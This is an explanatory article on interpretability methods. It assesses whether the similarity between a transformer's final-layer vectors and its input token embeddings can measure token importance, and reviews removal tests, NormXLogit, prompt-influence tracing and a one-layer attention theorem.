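# Similarity between final-layer representations and input token embeddings as a measure of token importance in transformers

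## What these explanations compute and what they claim to show

Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks that handle text as a sequence of vectors. When such a model labels a film review as negative or picks the next word of a sentence, developers and users often want to know which input words led to that result. Each word enters the network as a vector, which the network's layers then change. One family of explanations scores a word by how similar its starting vector is to a vector from the final layer. People who use these explanations take a high score to mean that the word mattered.

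The comparison itself takes one line of arithmetic. What it measures depends on how the layers turn the first vector into the last.

### From token to final vector

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative and receives the text "The film was dull". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the token's input embedding, written e_i for the token at position i. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the research in this area, each input embedding has 768 numbers. The word "dull" has the same input embedding in every text.

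BERT adds two vectors to the token embedding e_i before the first layer, one for the token's position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) treat the sum of all three as the input vector, so their results concern a slightly different vector from e_i alone.

Each layer then applies two operations. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, an attention head at position i computes

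Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

where x_j is the vector at position j as it enters the layer, W_V and W_O are learned matrices, and the weights a_ij are positive and sum to one. In an encoder such as BERT, j runs over the whole text. In a decoder, the design behind the GPT models, it runs only up to i, so a token draws on itself and on what came before it. Several heads work side by side and the layer adds up their outputs. After this step the vector at "dull" may carry material from "film", and the vector at "film" may carry material from "dull". This blending is context mixing. The second operation is a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

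Neither operation overwrites what was there. A skip connection adds the output of each block to the vector that went in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll these additions, and for a single position the result is

h_i = e_i + all attention outputs at i + all feed-forward outputs at i

The final-layer representation h_i is the vector at position i after the last layer. The input embedding is one term in the sum that produces h_i, which gives some initial reason to look for it there.

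The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Early transformers normalised after each block, while recent ones normalise before each block. Normalisation can change a vector's direction as well as its length, so a similarity score can differ depending on whether it is computed before or after the last normalisation.

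Finally, an output head turns one of the final vectors into logits, which are raw scores for the possible answers, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The position whose vector the head uses is the summary position. In a BERT classifier, this is the position of CLS, a special token that BERT places in front of every text. In a decoder, it is usually the position of the last token. In a language model, the head is a second table, called the unembedding matrix, that covers every token in the vocabulary. The logit for a token is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row or column in the table.

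In the film-review classifier, the head uses only the final vector at CLS, so the final vectors at "film" and "dull" are unused. If "dull" changed the label, attention must have carried information from its position to CLS at or before the last layer.

### Cosine similarity and the two scores

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

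The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. For example, the final vector h = (2, 1) has length √5, or about 2.236. Its cosine with (1, 0) is 2 / 2.236 = 0.894, and its cosine with (0, 1) is 1 / 2.236 = 0.447. Doubling h to (4, 2) would double both dot products but leave both cosines unchanged.

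The same-position score compares the two ends of one position:

same-position score of token i = cos(h_i, e_i)

The summary-to-token score compares every input embedding with the one vector that the output head uses, where s is the summary position:

summary-to-token score of token i = cos(h_s, e_i)

Either formula gives one number per input token, and the explanation is the ranking of those numbers.

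The same-position score can be low despite the skip connections. If e_i is (1, 0) and the layers add (1, 1), the final vector is (2, 1) and the score is 0.894. If the layers add (−1, 2) instead, the final vector is (0, 2) and the score is 0, although e_i is still a term in the sum. A high score means that the layers left the direction of the token's vector mostly unchanged, or pushed the vector further the same way. It is not obvious that this indicates importance, and at least one method is based on the opposite assumption. *SBERT-WK* (2020), a technique for building sentence vectors, gives more weight to words whose vectors change faster from layer to layer, on the reasoning that these words carry richer information.

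The idea behind the summary-to-token score is older than its use with transformers. In *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, Chen and Ji (2019) applied it to convolutional and recurrent networks. They took the cosine between the vector for a whole text and a vector for each word, and offered the few words with the highest cosines as the explanation. They stated their assumption that if the text vector helps to predict sentiment, the words most similar to it should share the text's overall sentiment. Unlike the plain score, their procedure first sent each word through the network by itself, so that both vectors came out of the same computation.

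### Two related readings

Much of the published evidence concerns close relatives of these scores, and two of them come up often enough to need names.

The nearest-token reading gives a label instead of a score. It takes a hidden vector h and finds the vocabulary token whose input embedding is closest to it:

label of h = the token t for which cos(h, e_t) is highest

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, apply the nearest-token reading to every layer of a BERT sentiment classifier and search the whole vocabulary. Brunner and colleagues first train a mapping from hidden vectors back to input vectors, then search only among the tokens of the same sentence. Their search is much easier, since their sentences average 58 tokens and BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000. The same-position score can be high even when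 the nearest-token reading gives a different word. For example, if a hidden vector has a cosine of 0.6 with its own token's embedding and 0.7 with another's, its label is not its own token.

Tokens can also have close embeddings without meaning the same thing. For the word "ashamed", the five closest tokens that Conti and colleagues list at the embedding stage are "ashamed" itself, "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". A vector that points towards "ashamed" therefore tends to point towards "proud" as well, which is a problem when explaining a sentiment classifier because the two words usually express opposite sentiments.

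The head reading drops the input embedding altogether. It applies the model's own output head to the final vector of each token, as if that token were the summary position, and takes the resulting logit as the token's score:

head reading of token i = Head(h_i), at the class the model predicted

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) uses this score as one half of its method. Unlike cosine similarity, the score depends on the vector's length. For example, if the head computes the "negative" logit as the dot product with (1, 0), the vector (2, 1) scores 2 and the vector (4, 2) scores 4. The sign shows whether a token scores for or against the predicted class. Because the head is task-specific, the same token in the same text can score high for one class and low for another, whereas the plain scores do not vary by class.

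Reading a final vector with a language model's head is similar to taking its cosine with the token embeddings. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes multiplying a hidden state from any layer by the embedding matrix, as though it were the output of the last layer. This is possible when a model is "tied", meaning that it uses one table for both input embeddings and unembedding. Apart from normalisation and any bias term, the logit for token t in a tied model is ‖h‖ ‖e_t‖ cos(h, e_t), where h is the final hidden state and e_t is the token's embedding, so the head reading and the cosine differ only by the lengths of the vectors. The summary-to-token score in a tied decoder therefore largely measures how strongly the model predicts that an input token will come next. For example, after "The film was", a decoder about to output "dull" has a final vector pointing towards "dull",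 which is not yet in the text.

Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, study a score closely related to the summary-to-token score. They take the single vector that a language model produces for a whole text in search applications and compute its dot product with the output-layer vector of every token in the vocabulary. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?" the top tokens include "disease", the singular of a word in the text, and "birds", which is not in the text. Their measures count how often the top tokens overlap with the text. This is evidence about resemblance, but it does not show how the text's vector would change if "diseases" were removed.

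### Token importance and the removal test

Token importance here means an effect on the output: how much the model's output changes when someone removes, masks or replaces the token. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest version. If f(x) is the probability the model assigns to its answer for the input x, the importance of token i is

f(x) − f(x without token i)

A value of zero means that deleting the token made no difference. A related measure replaces the token instead of deleting it. *Date Fragments* (2025), a study of how models handle dates, defines a token's importance as the fall in the probability of a given answer when an unrelated token takes its place, as when "Chicago" replaces "Dallas". The study also applies the unembedding matrix to the vector at each position, but treats this as a separate measurement. Deleting "dull", masking it and replacing it with "long" can produce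 three different numbers, so an importance value depends on which change the researcher chose.

The words a model depends on can differ from those a human reader finds relevant. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews naming a certain director are nearly always positive. A reader asked to explain a positive label would underline "gripping", but removing that word might barely change the model's output, while removing the director's name might change it a lot. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it matches human judgment and faithful if it matches what the model depends on. A plausible explanation of this classifier would hide its reliance on the director's name, which a developer needs to know about.

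Studies presented as explaining predictions do not always test for faithfulness. Chen and Ji's main test used a dictionary of sentiment scores to check whether the words in an explanation had the same sentiment as the model's prediction. They compared their cosine explanations with LIME, a method that runs the model on many versions of a text with words left out and fits a simple linear model to the results. On a set of IMDB film reviews, the cosine method scored 0.74 for a recurrent network and 0.23 for a convolutional one, while LIME scored 0.78 and 0.76. Chen and Ji suspected that the cosine method varied more because it uses only the text's representation, while LIME is tied to the model's predictions. The gap is suggestive, but comparing words with a dictionary cannot establish which ones the network depended on.

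The usual check for faithfulness is a removal test. The researcher deletes or masks the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures the change in the output. A common summary is AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve". Abbasi and colleagues define it for m texts as

AOPC(K%) = (1/m) Σ_n [ f_ŷ(X_n) − f_ŷ(X_n \ K) ]

where X_n is the n-th text, X_n \ K is the same text after the researcher has deleted or masked the top K% of its tokens, and f_ŷ is the probability of the class ŷ that the model predicted for the full text. Higher is better, because a good explanation finds the tokens whose loss hurts the prediction most.

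Suppose a model gives the three-token text "truly dull film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. One explanation ranks "dull" first, then "truly", then "film". Deleting the top third leaves "truly film" and lowers the probability to 0.40, a drop of 0.55. Deleting the top two thirds leaves "film" at 0.50, a drop of 0.45. A rival explanation ranks "film" first. Deleting that token leaves "truly dull" at 0.93, a drop of 0.02, so the first explanation scores better on this test. If the probability for a second text drops by 0.15 when its top third is deleted, the first explanation's AOPC at that level is the mean of 0.55 and 0.15, or 0.35. Researchers often average again over several values of K.

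An AOPC value means little without a baseline, since removing words at random also damages a text. When Abbasi and colleagues masked tokens in random order for a BERT model trained on film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.245. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) uses a variant of the test that leaves the text intact and zeroes, layer by layer, the vectors that a token passes on through attention. One run removes the tokens that a method ranks highest, which should hurt the model's performance, and a separate run removes those it ranks lowest, which should not. All of these tests at least intervene on the model, although a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

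### Why a similarity score appeals

If a token's importance is the effect of removing it, the direct way to measure it is to remove the token and rerun the model. Testing each token of a 360-token text once takes 361 runs, including one on the full text. Testing every pair takes another 64,620. LIME tests only a sample of the possible deletions, as does SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words. Even so, *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) reports that each explanation typically requires thousands of altered sentences.

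Gradient methods avoid the deletions by calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input embedding. This requires a backward pass through the network, which takes time and memory. A popular variant called integrated gradients repeats the calculation at many steps between the real input and a blank one. Abbasi and colleagues generally used 50 steps, but used 25 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 because they lacked the computing resources for 50.

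A similarity score needs only one ordinary forward pass. The pass produces every h_i, and the input embeddings are already in a table, so the only remaining step is to compute one cosine per token. In BERT, that takes a few thousand multiplications, against tens of millions per token for the pass itself. Anyone who can see the model's internal vectors could therefore attach such an explanation to every prediction with almost no extra computation, which would be infeasible if each explanation took thousands of runs. The head reading needs nearly as little computation.

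Measuring similarity saves computation, but only because it never observes what the model does when a token is absent. Rahulamathavan and colleagues ran into this limitation when they compared the vector at CLS with the vectors of the individual words inside BERT. The similarity correlated with the importance scores from LIME and SHAP, but they judged the correlation insufficient by itself and trained a small additional network on those scores.

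### Three assumptions

Reading a similarity score as token importance takes up to three assumptions, depending on the score.

The position assumption holds that the final vector at position i still represents the input token at position i. This would be false if context mixing had replaced most of the vector's original information with information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers commonly made this assumption without justifying it, for instance when they described attention between two hidden vectors as attention between two words. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that when a method matches the tokens of two texts by their final vectors, a match between those vectors is not a match between the input tokens.

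The comparability assumption is that the angle between a final-layer vector and an input embedding is meaningful. This assumption would be false if the model used different directions for the same word at its input and output, because the cosine would then compare coordinates that have no common meaning. The cosine can be computed even if the assumption is false, since both vectors have the same number of entries.

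How safe this assumption is depends partly on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion upwards. The same paper reports the average cosine between a token's input embedding and its output vector in two untied models. It was 0.012 in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports the same pattern in several other untied models. In such a model, a final vector could point in the same direction as the output vector for "dull" and still have a cosine of about zero with the input embedding of "dull". Tying removes this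 obstacle, but it does not make the final vector a description of the input.

The influence assumption is that the tokens whose input embeddings resemble the final vector are the ones that changed the output. It would be false if a token could change the prediction without making the final vector more similar to its embedding, or could increase that similarity with no effect on the prediction. The word "not" is a candidate for the first case because it can reverse a classifier's prediction, and nothing requires the resulting vector to resemble the embedding of "not".

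The scores and readings do not all rest on the same assumptions.

| Score or reading | What it compares | What it needs in order to show importance |
|---|---|---|
| Same-position score | h_i with e_i | Position, comparability, influence |
| Summary-to-token score | Final vector at the summary position with e_i | Comparability, influence |
| Nearest-token reading | A hidden vector with every input embedding in the vocabulary | Comparability for the label; position and influence to credit the token at that position |
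| Head reading | h_i with the output head | Position, influence |

A result about one row is evidence about another only if both rely on the assumption it tests. Head readings that pass a removal test support the position and influence assumptions for the model tested. This isn't evidence that cosines with input embeddings are meaningful in that model, because the head reading doesn't use those cosines. Evidence that final vectors lose information about their own tokens counts heavily against the same-position score and the head reading. It counts much less against the summary-to-token score, which takes each token's identity directly from the embedding table.

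## The view that similarity to the output reveals the important tokens

In support of their method, NormXLogit, Abbasi and colleagues argue that a token's similarity to a classifier's summary vector indicates the token's importance. In BERT, this summary is the final vector at CLS. The vector that enters the first layer at CLS is the same for every text, so any difference between two texts' final CLS vectors must come from the other tokens through attention. Fine-tuning adapts a general model to one task by training it further, which leads it to draw on the tokens that help with that task. The final CLS vector should therefore contain more information from those tokens than from the rest, and should resemble them more.

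The argument also needs the position assumption, that a final vector still represents its own token. Abbasi and colleagues support this by pointing to the skip connections and citing a 2021 analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, who split the output of an attention block into a part that preserves the token's own vector and a part that mixes in other tokens. The preserving part was larger, and Abbasi and colleagues infer that final vectors still carry the identity of their input tokens. But a result about single attention blocks doesn't establish this for the final layer. If each of the 12 layers in BERT-base kept 80% of a token's own material and replaced the rest, only about 7% would remain at the end, so the claim has to be checked with measurements taken at the last layer.

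### Scoring each token with the output head

Abbasi and colleagues argue that CLS resembles the important tokens, but they use the head reading rather than a cosine. They call this reading LogAt, short for "logit attribution".

LogAt is presented as a way to find the tokens most similar to CLS, but it compares tokens only by the logit the head gives them. Suppose the head takes the first entry of a final vector as the "negative" logit. If the final vector is (3, 1) at CLS and (3, −9) at "dull", both give a logit of 3, although the vectors are perpendicular and their cosine is 0. Comparing only logits is an advantage over the cosine for explaining a prediction, because the logit excludes anything in the vectors that doesn't affect the class.

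Some tasks call for a number instead of a class. In STS-B, a set of sentence pairs, the model predicts how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. For such tasks the score is a distance:

LogAt score of token i = | Head(h_i) − Head(h_s) |

where h_s is the final vector at the summary position. This version fits the argument badly. If the model predicts 4.2, a token whose own reading is 4.0 scores 0.2, and a token whose reading is 1.0 scores 3.2. Taken at face value, the formula puts the tokens that least resemble CLS at the top. Good results on STS-B would therefore not support the claim that resemblance to the summary vector marks importance.

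NormXLogit adds one more factor, the length of the token's input embedding:

NormXLogit score of token i = ‖e_i‖ × LogAt score of token i

Abbasi and colleagues take the idea from Oyama and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that tokens with longer embeddings carry more information and tend to be rarer. They add that attention sums vectors, so longer vectors should contribute more to the sum. For example, if "film" has a logit of 3.0 and an embedding of length 1.0, and "dull" has a logit of 2.5 and an embedding of length 1.4, multiplying logit by length gives 3.0 and 3.5, so "dull" moves ahead of "film". The method uses the input embedding only here, and it uses only the length, not the direction that the cosine depends on.

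### Results of the removal tests

Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, the later and related DeBERTa, and the decoder Llama 2. Besides STS-B, they used three classification tasks. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences, the MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. They masked the highest-ranked tokens in BERT and DeBERTa and deleted them in Llama 2. The table gives the AOPC averaged over removal levels from 10% to 90%. "Best gradient method" gives the highest score among three gradient-based methods. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the layers of BERT-like models, was not available for DeBERTa or Llama 2.

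| Task and model | Random order | Best gradient method | Embedding norm alone | LogAt | NormXLogit | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Llama 2 | 0.256 | 0.236 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.341 | – |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 0.266 | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.386 | – |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.245 | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.574 |
| MultiNLI, Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 | – |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa | 0.445 | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.548 | 0.566 | – |
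| MultiNLI, BERT | 0.361 | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 | 0.284 | 0.353 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 | – |
| QNLI, DeBERTa | 0.306 | 0.382 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.474 | – |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.460 |

LogAt beats random order in all nine rows and the best gradient method in seven. NormXLogit beats the gradient methods in eight. These results are good evidence that final vectors at ordinary positions hold information about which tokens the prediction depends on, even though the model never applies its head to those vectors. NormXLogit is also faster, taking 0.36 seconds for a 512-token input to BERT, compared with 1.79 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for DecompX.

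Some of the comparisons make the method look better than it is. On SST-2 with Llama 2, all three gradient methods did worse than random order, so beating them there is weak evidence for the method. On SST-2 with DeBERTa, LogAt reaches only 0.377, while the embedding norm alone, which doesn't depend on the output, reaches 0.360. DecompX beats both scores in every row where it is available. The gap is small on MultiNLI but large on SST-2, where NormXLogit's gain over random order is 0.178 and DecompX's is 0.329.

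On STS-B, Abbasi and colleagues measured how well the model's predictions still correlated with human ratings after removing tokens, so a lower correlation is better. In Llama 2, LogAt reduced the correlation to 0.167, compared with 0.283 for random order. In DeBERTa, LogAt reduced it only to 0.423, compared with 0.430 for random order, while the embedding norm alone reduced it to 0.199. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the norm's success to the dataset, where paired sentences often begin alike and the rarer words that distinguish them come towards the end.

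A second test reverses the procedure by keeping only the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the prediction falls, so a good explanation should produce a small drop. On SST-2 with BERT, NormXLogit did well, with a drop of 0.171 against 0.241 for random order. On MultiNLI it did worse than random order in both BERT (0.381 against 0.362) and Llama 2 (0.432 against 0.404). Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the method finds tokens that matter through their interactions with the surrounding words, and that these tokens matter less when those words are removed. That can be only part of the reason, because other methods did better on the same texts. For BERT on MultiNLI, the drop was 0.221 with integrated gradients and 0.157 with DecompX.

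Abbasi and colleagues also experimented with sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts, in which one known word determines the correct form of another. In "The sister of doctors writes", the verb must be "writes", not "write", because its subject is "sister". They hid the verb from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and scored every other token by its logit for the correct form, multiplied by its embedding norm. In almost every layer, these scores gave the deciding word more weight than three other attribution methods did.

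The logit for the word "plural" ranked the deciding words even better, with an average precision of 0.50 at layer 7, against 0.35 for the embedding norm alone. Abbasi and colleagues report that in the upper layers the vectors at the deciding words become increasingly similar to "plural", a word that appears in none of the example sentences they print. The logit therefore reflects a word's grammatical role in its sentence. This is useful for finding influential words, but it fits poorly with the premise that final vectors work as evidence because they preserve the identity of the input token.

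None of these experiments tests the same-position or summary-to-token score. They support the assumptions about position and influence but not the comparability assumption, which the head reading does not require.

### Following a prediction through a prompt

A decoder gives the head reading a second meaning. Each position sees only itself and what came before, so the final vector at position i is exactly the summary vector the model would have produced if the text had stopped there. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, build a method on this, called Token Distribution Dynamics. It explains why a model prefers one next word, the target, to an alternative. At each position they apply the language-model head and compute

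r_i = p_i(target) − p_i(alternative)

where p_i is the probability distribution over the next token after the first i tokens. The importance of token i is the change it brings, r_i − r_(i−1).

For the prompt "Joel complains about those", the target might be "drivers" and the alternative "driver". If the difference between their probabilities is 0.01 after "about" and 0.06 after "those", then "those" receives a score of 0.05, the increase. All the values come from one forward pass.

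This forward variant does better than a plain head reading could be expected to, because the subtraction removes what the earlier tokens had already contributed. The subtraction also makes the score less of a similarity, since r_i − r_(i−1) measures the effect of adding a token to a shorter text. Its weakness is that the prediction to be explained is the one for the full text, not the shorter one. For example, the model's preference between "drivers" and "driver" directly after "Joel" may have little to do with its preference at the end of the sentence.

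Feng and colleagues also define a backward variant, which starts from the last token and adds the earlier ones one at a time, reading the prediction at the end each time. It runs the model on a different piece of the prompt for each token, so it belongs with the methods that delete text and rerun the model. A third variant adds the two scores.

They tested the variants on 11 BLiMP datasets and five decoders, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Their version of AOPC starts from a prompt of blanks, restores tokens from the most important down, and measures the target's probability relative to the alternative, so higher is again better. The forward variant scored 67.3% on GPT-2 and 62.8% on Llama 2, compared with 64.7% and 60.0% for the best competing method. Its lead across the five models ranged from 2.2 to 3.8 percentage points. The backward variant beat the forward one on every model, by 0.9 to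 4.2 points on this measure. The single-pass reading thus compares well with gradient methods, but observing the final prediction directly works better.

Feng and colleagues also used the combined variant to reduce toxic output. They took 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text and blanked out the 15% of tokens with the highest scores for toxic continuations. The average toxicity of GPT-2's output fell from 0.49 to 0.20, compared with 0.24 and 0.26 when they chose the tokens with each of two gradient methods.

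### Text embeddings and key tokens

Nie and colleagues take dot products between a text's vector and the vocabulary's output vectors, which is closer to the summary-to-token score. They study eight systems that adapt language models to produce text vectors. The underlying models are GPT-Neo and OPT with 1.3 billion parameters and LLaMA and Mistral with 7 billion. Two systems only add a prompt that asks for the text's meaning in one word. The other six use contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Four systems take the final vector at the last token, and four average the final vectors of all positions.

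Nie and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by these dot products for each of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. One of their measures, Hit@10, is the share of texts that contain at least one of the ten top-ranked tokens. It was high for nearly all the models, but also for the original language models before their conversion, where the matching tokens were often words like "and" and "the". The conversion changed which tokens matched. For a sentence about the release dates of a video game, the converted models produced tokens such as "game" and "November".

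A stricter measure is the share of the top k tokens in the ranking that occur in the text, where k is the number of distinct tokens in the text. This share was low for all eight systems. The text vector is reliably similar to a few words of the text, but most of the tokens it is most similar to are related words that don't occur there. The rest of the ranking would therefore be much less useful than the first few matches to someone who wanted to rank all the words of an input by importance.

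Nie and colleagues traced the change to a single direction. They computed the principal components of the original models' text vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors extend along them. In most of the systems, conversion mainly reduced the first component, which had mostly raised the scores of uninformative tokens. When they subtracted a suitable amount of it from an original GPT-Neo vector, more of the text's meaningful words ranked among the highest-scoring tokens, without any training. More generally, this means that a direction shared by all texts can hide a vector's resemblance to the meaningful tokens, so a dot product or cosine computed without correcting for it may favour "the" over "game".

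The tokens that best match a document's vector retain much of the information that makes it useful for search. Nie and colleagues replaced each document's vector with scores for only its top-ranked tokens, and added top-ranked tokens to each query. With the system GritLM, search quality fell from 0.792 to 0.703 on a set of scientific claims and from 0.632 to 0.526 on a set of arguments. The shortened vectors generally kept at least about 80% of the original performance. But they still contained at least 1,000 tokens per document, so the result does not show that a few key words are enough.

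The top tokens also depend on the task, as the argument about summary vectors predicts. Two of the systems differ only in their training data. For "I dislike apples", the top four tokens in the system trained to judge whether sentences have the same meaning were "dislike", "disliked", "hate" and "hates", and "apple" was fifth. In the system trained for search, the top tokens were a mix of words for disliking and words for apples. A task instruction had a similar effect. Without one, the top tokens for "I really enjoyed the movie last night" were all variants of "movie", "cinema" and "watched". With an instruction to classify the emotion, they were "joy", "happiness" and "love".

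This last example supports the view less than it first appears to. The word that conveys the emotion is "enjoyed", but the top tokens are names for the answer. The vector has moved towards the answer the model derived from "enjoyed", and that answer is a different token with a related meaning. When the answer and the evidence for it share a word, as with "dislike", the ranking looks like an explanation.

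These findings may not fully carry over to the plain score, for two reasons. First, Nie and colleagues compare text vectors with the output matrix, whose vectors differ from the input embeddings in an untied model. Second, they did not find the effect in many smaller embedding models, including several with fewer than a billion parameters. They suspect that the output heads of BERT-type models do too much computation between the text vector and the token matrix. The evidence therefore comes from larger decoders, but much of the work on explaining classifiers uses BERT.

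### Tracing copied words to their source

Similarity is most naturally used where the output repeats the input. When a language model answers a question about a document, it often copies phrases from the document and joins them with its own wording. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) uses this copying to find the source passage for each part of an answer. It runs the document, the question and the finished answer through the model together and takes each token's hidden vector at one chosen layer.

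The method then counts an answer token as copied if its cosine similarity with at least one document token exceeds a threshold. To locate the source of a copied phrase, the method averages the vectors of the phrase's tokens and finds the document tokens most similar to that average. It tries windows of different lengths around each of these tokens, averages the vectors within each window, and selects the window whose average is closest to that of the phrase.

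Copied text suits this procedure because the same word occurs in both places, so the two hidden vectors start from the same input embedding. The neighbouring words are often the same too, so context mixing pushes both vectors in similar directions. If the contexts differed, this mixing would make the vectors harder to match. Context also helps to separate repeated words. If "2012" occurs five times in a report, the occurrence next to the copied phrase should match best. Both vectors also come from the same layer, so comparing them avoids the problem of relating the model's last layer to its input embeddings.

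Phukan and colleagues report that the method matches or beats GPT-4 at finding copied phrases and their sources. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) quote results in which the method, using Llama 2, identified the right source in 87.5% of cases on one dataset and 77.3% on another. GPT-4 scored 90.6% and 62.1%. When they reran the method, it scored about ten points lower on both datasets.

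These figures measure whether the method finds the place in the document that the words came from, not what changed the model's output. For QuoteSum, where the method scored 87.5%, they could not measure the latter, because the answers were written by people and not by the model that supplied the vectors. When a model does write the answer, copying makes it likely that the source passage had an effect, since the exact words would be hard to produce without it. Phukan and colleagues restrict their claim to words copied verbatim. This reason for trusting similarity does not apply to a film-review classifier, which outputs a label that may share no words with the review.

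### A one-layer model where the argument holds

A theorem gives the view its firmest support, for a much simpler network. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analyse a classifier with a single attention layer, whose output for a text of T tokens is

f = Σ_i q_i (e_i · v), with q_i = exp(p · e_i) / Σ_j exp(p · e_j)

Here p is the embedding of CLS, v is a fixed output vector of length 1, and q_i is the attention weight on token i. A positive f means a positive label. The summary vector is Σ_i q_i e_i, a weighted average of the input embeddings.

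The assumptions behind similarity scores largely hold in this network. No layer changes a token's vector before the average, so the vector at each position still represents its token. The summary vector is made of input embeddings, so comparing it with them is meaningful. Each token adds exactly q_i (e_i · v) to the output, which is its attention weight multiplied by its head reading.

The theorem concerns what training does to the embeddings. For each token s in the vocabulary, Wu and colleagues define an average signed frequency over n training texts:

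α_s = (occurrences of s in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (nT)

Suppose there are four reviews of three tokens each, two positive and two negative. If "film" appears once in every review, its α is 0. If "dull" appears once in each negative review and nowhere else, its α is −2/12, or about −0.17. Wu and colleagues prove that when training starts from small random embeddings, a single training step with step size η changes the embedding of s to

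new e_s = old e_s + (η/2) α_s v + a small error

Random vectors in a wide network are almost perpendicular to each other, so at the start the attention weights are all close to 1/T and the output is close to zero for every text. Each occurrence of a token in a positive text then moves its embedding towards v, and each occurrence in a negative text moves it away by the same amount. The net movement is proportional to α_s. For example, the embedding of "dull" moves away from v, while the embedding of "film" stays roughly where it was.

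Alignment with v is not yet importance, even here. If token i has the head reading s_i = e_i · v, deleting it and letting the remaining attention weights rescale changes the output by

f − f(without token i) = q_i (s_i − f) / (1 − q_i)

A token with a high reading may still barely affect the output if it gets almost no attention weight. The second half of the analysis addresses this possibility. Wu and colleagues freeze the embeddings after the first step and train only p. They assume that every text contains exactly one token that occurs only with that text's label, and that all its other tokens are perfectly balanced between the labels. Under this assumption, p grows without limit, and if its direction settles, the label-specific token gets the highest attention weight in each text. A balanced token may tie with it, though Wu and colleagues give further conditions that rule this out. Without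 ties, nearly all the weight goes to the label-specific token, so the summary vector approaches that token's embedding. The summary-to-token score therefore approaches 1 for the token that decides the output.

These guarantees require far more dimensions than models have in practice. The error is guaranteed to be at most 11η divided by the fourth root of the number of dimensions. For the alignment term to exceed this limit, the network needs more than (22/|α_s|)^4 dimensions, which is over 234,000 even for the greatest possible α of 1. BERT's base version has 768. The result about attention requires over 10^44 dimensions even for two training texts of two tokens each. Bounds like these tend to overstate what is needed, and the experiments suggest that they do here. Wu and colleagues trained the one-layer network fully on IMDB and Yelp reviews and found that embeddings of words typical of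 positive reviews pointed along v, while those of words typical of negative reviews pointed against it. A two-layer version with a skip connection and normalisation gave similar results.

The plots show a different relation from the one in the theorem. They compare alignment with the difference between a word's counts in positive and negative reviews, divided by the word's total count, whereas α divides that difference by the size of the whole dataset. Suppose "good" appears 600 times in positive reviews and 400 times in negative ones, while "masterpiece" appears 50 times in positive reviews and twice in negative ones. By α, "good" should align more strongly, because its counts differ by 200 and those of "masterpiece" differ by 48. But "masterpiece" scores much higher on the plotted measure, at 0.92 compared with 0.20.

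The result does not cover several features of a deep model. BERT's embeddings come mostly from training on missing words in general text, before the model sees any sentiment label, so their directions reflect much besides word frequencies in a labelled dataset. Its layers also mix and transform the vectors many times before they reach the head, so the summary vector is no longer an average of input embeddings. The signed frequency is also calculated for each word across a whole dataset, so "good" has the same value in "good" and "not good". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not describe how a model learns the relations between tokens. They conjecture that in deeper networks the early layers learn those relations and the later layers classify by the frequencies of the resulting combinations. If so, the vectors that align with the output near the end of the network would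 represent combinations like "not good", and a high score at "good" would have to be shared with "not".

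## The view that similarity shows resemblance rather than influence

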